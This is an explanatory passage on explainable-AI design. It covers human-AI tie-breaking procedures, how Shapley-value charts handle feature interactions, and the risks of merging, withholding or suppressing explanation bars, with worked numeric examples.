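Sending a case to a second person depends less on whether the first is willing to reconsider. Berger and colleagues analysed ten data sets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. In their procedure, a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides the case when they disagree. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but 20 to 49 per cent of cases needed the second person.

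When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time, while independent tie-breakers agreed with it 71 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice rejected it 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for tie-breakers. Using tie-breakers still did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. Explanations did not clearly improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

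These results concern predictions, not explanations. A colleague who only looks at the same marked bar may misread it in the same way, so the colleague should run the model with changed inputs, a check that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the mark.

### Showing the interaction or merging the features

For the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, a small table can replace the warning on x₂ and x₃. It shows the model's output when x₁ is 1:

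| | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ = 1 | 3 | 5 |

A reader can see directly that raising x₂ matters only if x₃ is not zero. The displays in the study of unintuitive words offer some support for showing people the underlying pattern instead of cautioning them about it. But the experts who tried FINCH struggled with its view of interactions, and a table becomes hard to use with more than two features.

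The chart can also give the interaction its own bar. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Kumar and colleagues compare with their residual, assigns values to both single features and pairs. Here it gives 1 to x₁, 0 to x₂ and x₃ on their own, and 2 to the pair. The values still add up to 3, and the pair's bar shows the missing effect. However, a reader who overlooks that bar may conclude from the two zeros that x₂ and x₃ don't matter.

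A simpler remedy is to merge x₂ and x₃ into one feature. The explanation then has only two orders to average:

| Order | x₁ adds | The pair {x₂, x₃} adds |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 1 | 2 |
| The pair first | 1 | 2 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 1 | 2 |

Each feature adds the same amount whichever one is added first, so the values are 1 and 2 and there is no residual. In the invented house example, merging area and district into one bar gives +100,000 euros, and the bar for age is −10,000 euros. These bars no longer depend on how SHAP divides the interaction between area and district.

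Once x₂ and x₃ are merged, the chart no longer separates their effects. It doesn't show that x₂ has no effect without x₃, and the additive model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ would produce exactly the same merged chart. Even with no residual, the merged bar doesn't predict how the output will change when one feature changes. Raising x₂ from 1 to 2 increases the output by 2 in the interacting model but by only 1 in the additive one. Merging therefore suits features that belong together in practice, such as latitude and longitude, but not floor area and district when an owner is deciding whether to build an extension, because she can change only the floor area.

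Merging features also works only if the interactions form small groups. If every feature interacts with every other, removing the residual requires merging them all, and the chart then has a single bar for the whole difference between the prediction and the average.

### Withholding or suppressing the bar

If people keep misreading a bar, the designer can remove it and leave a blank space with a label giving the reason. But the remaining bars no longer add up to the prediction, and readers may assume that the missing feature is unimportant. In the office model, removing the bar for light would have hidden the feature that most needed attention. The designer could instead replace both interacting bars with their total, which for x₂ and x₃ is the same as merging them.

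Suppression is harder to notice because it leaves a smaller bar in place. In Wang and colleagues' version for LIME, the software penalises large coefficients on inexact inputs when it fits the linear model. People trusted the system more with suppressed bars, although the prediction model still depended on the inexact inputs as much as before.

Suppose the model for the industrial pump adds 0.4 percentage points of risk per degree of bearing temperature, but suppression reduces this to 0.1 in the explanation. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too low, the estimated risk is 0.8 points too low. The engineer would calculate an error of only 0.2 points from the chart, so she would lack the evidence that she needs a better thermometer.

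Wang and colleagues expect that suppressed explanations would also lead people to trust wrong predictions. Training the prediction model to depend less on uncertain inputs would avoid the mismatch, but this requires the ability to retrain the model. When that is not possible, they recommend keeping the ordinary bars with their ranges as the main explanation and showing the suppressed version as a supplement.
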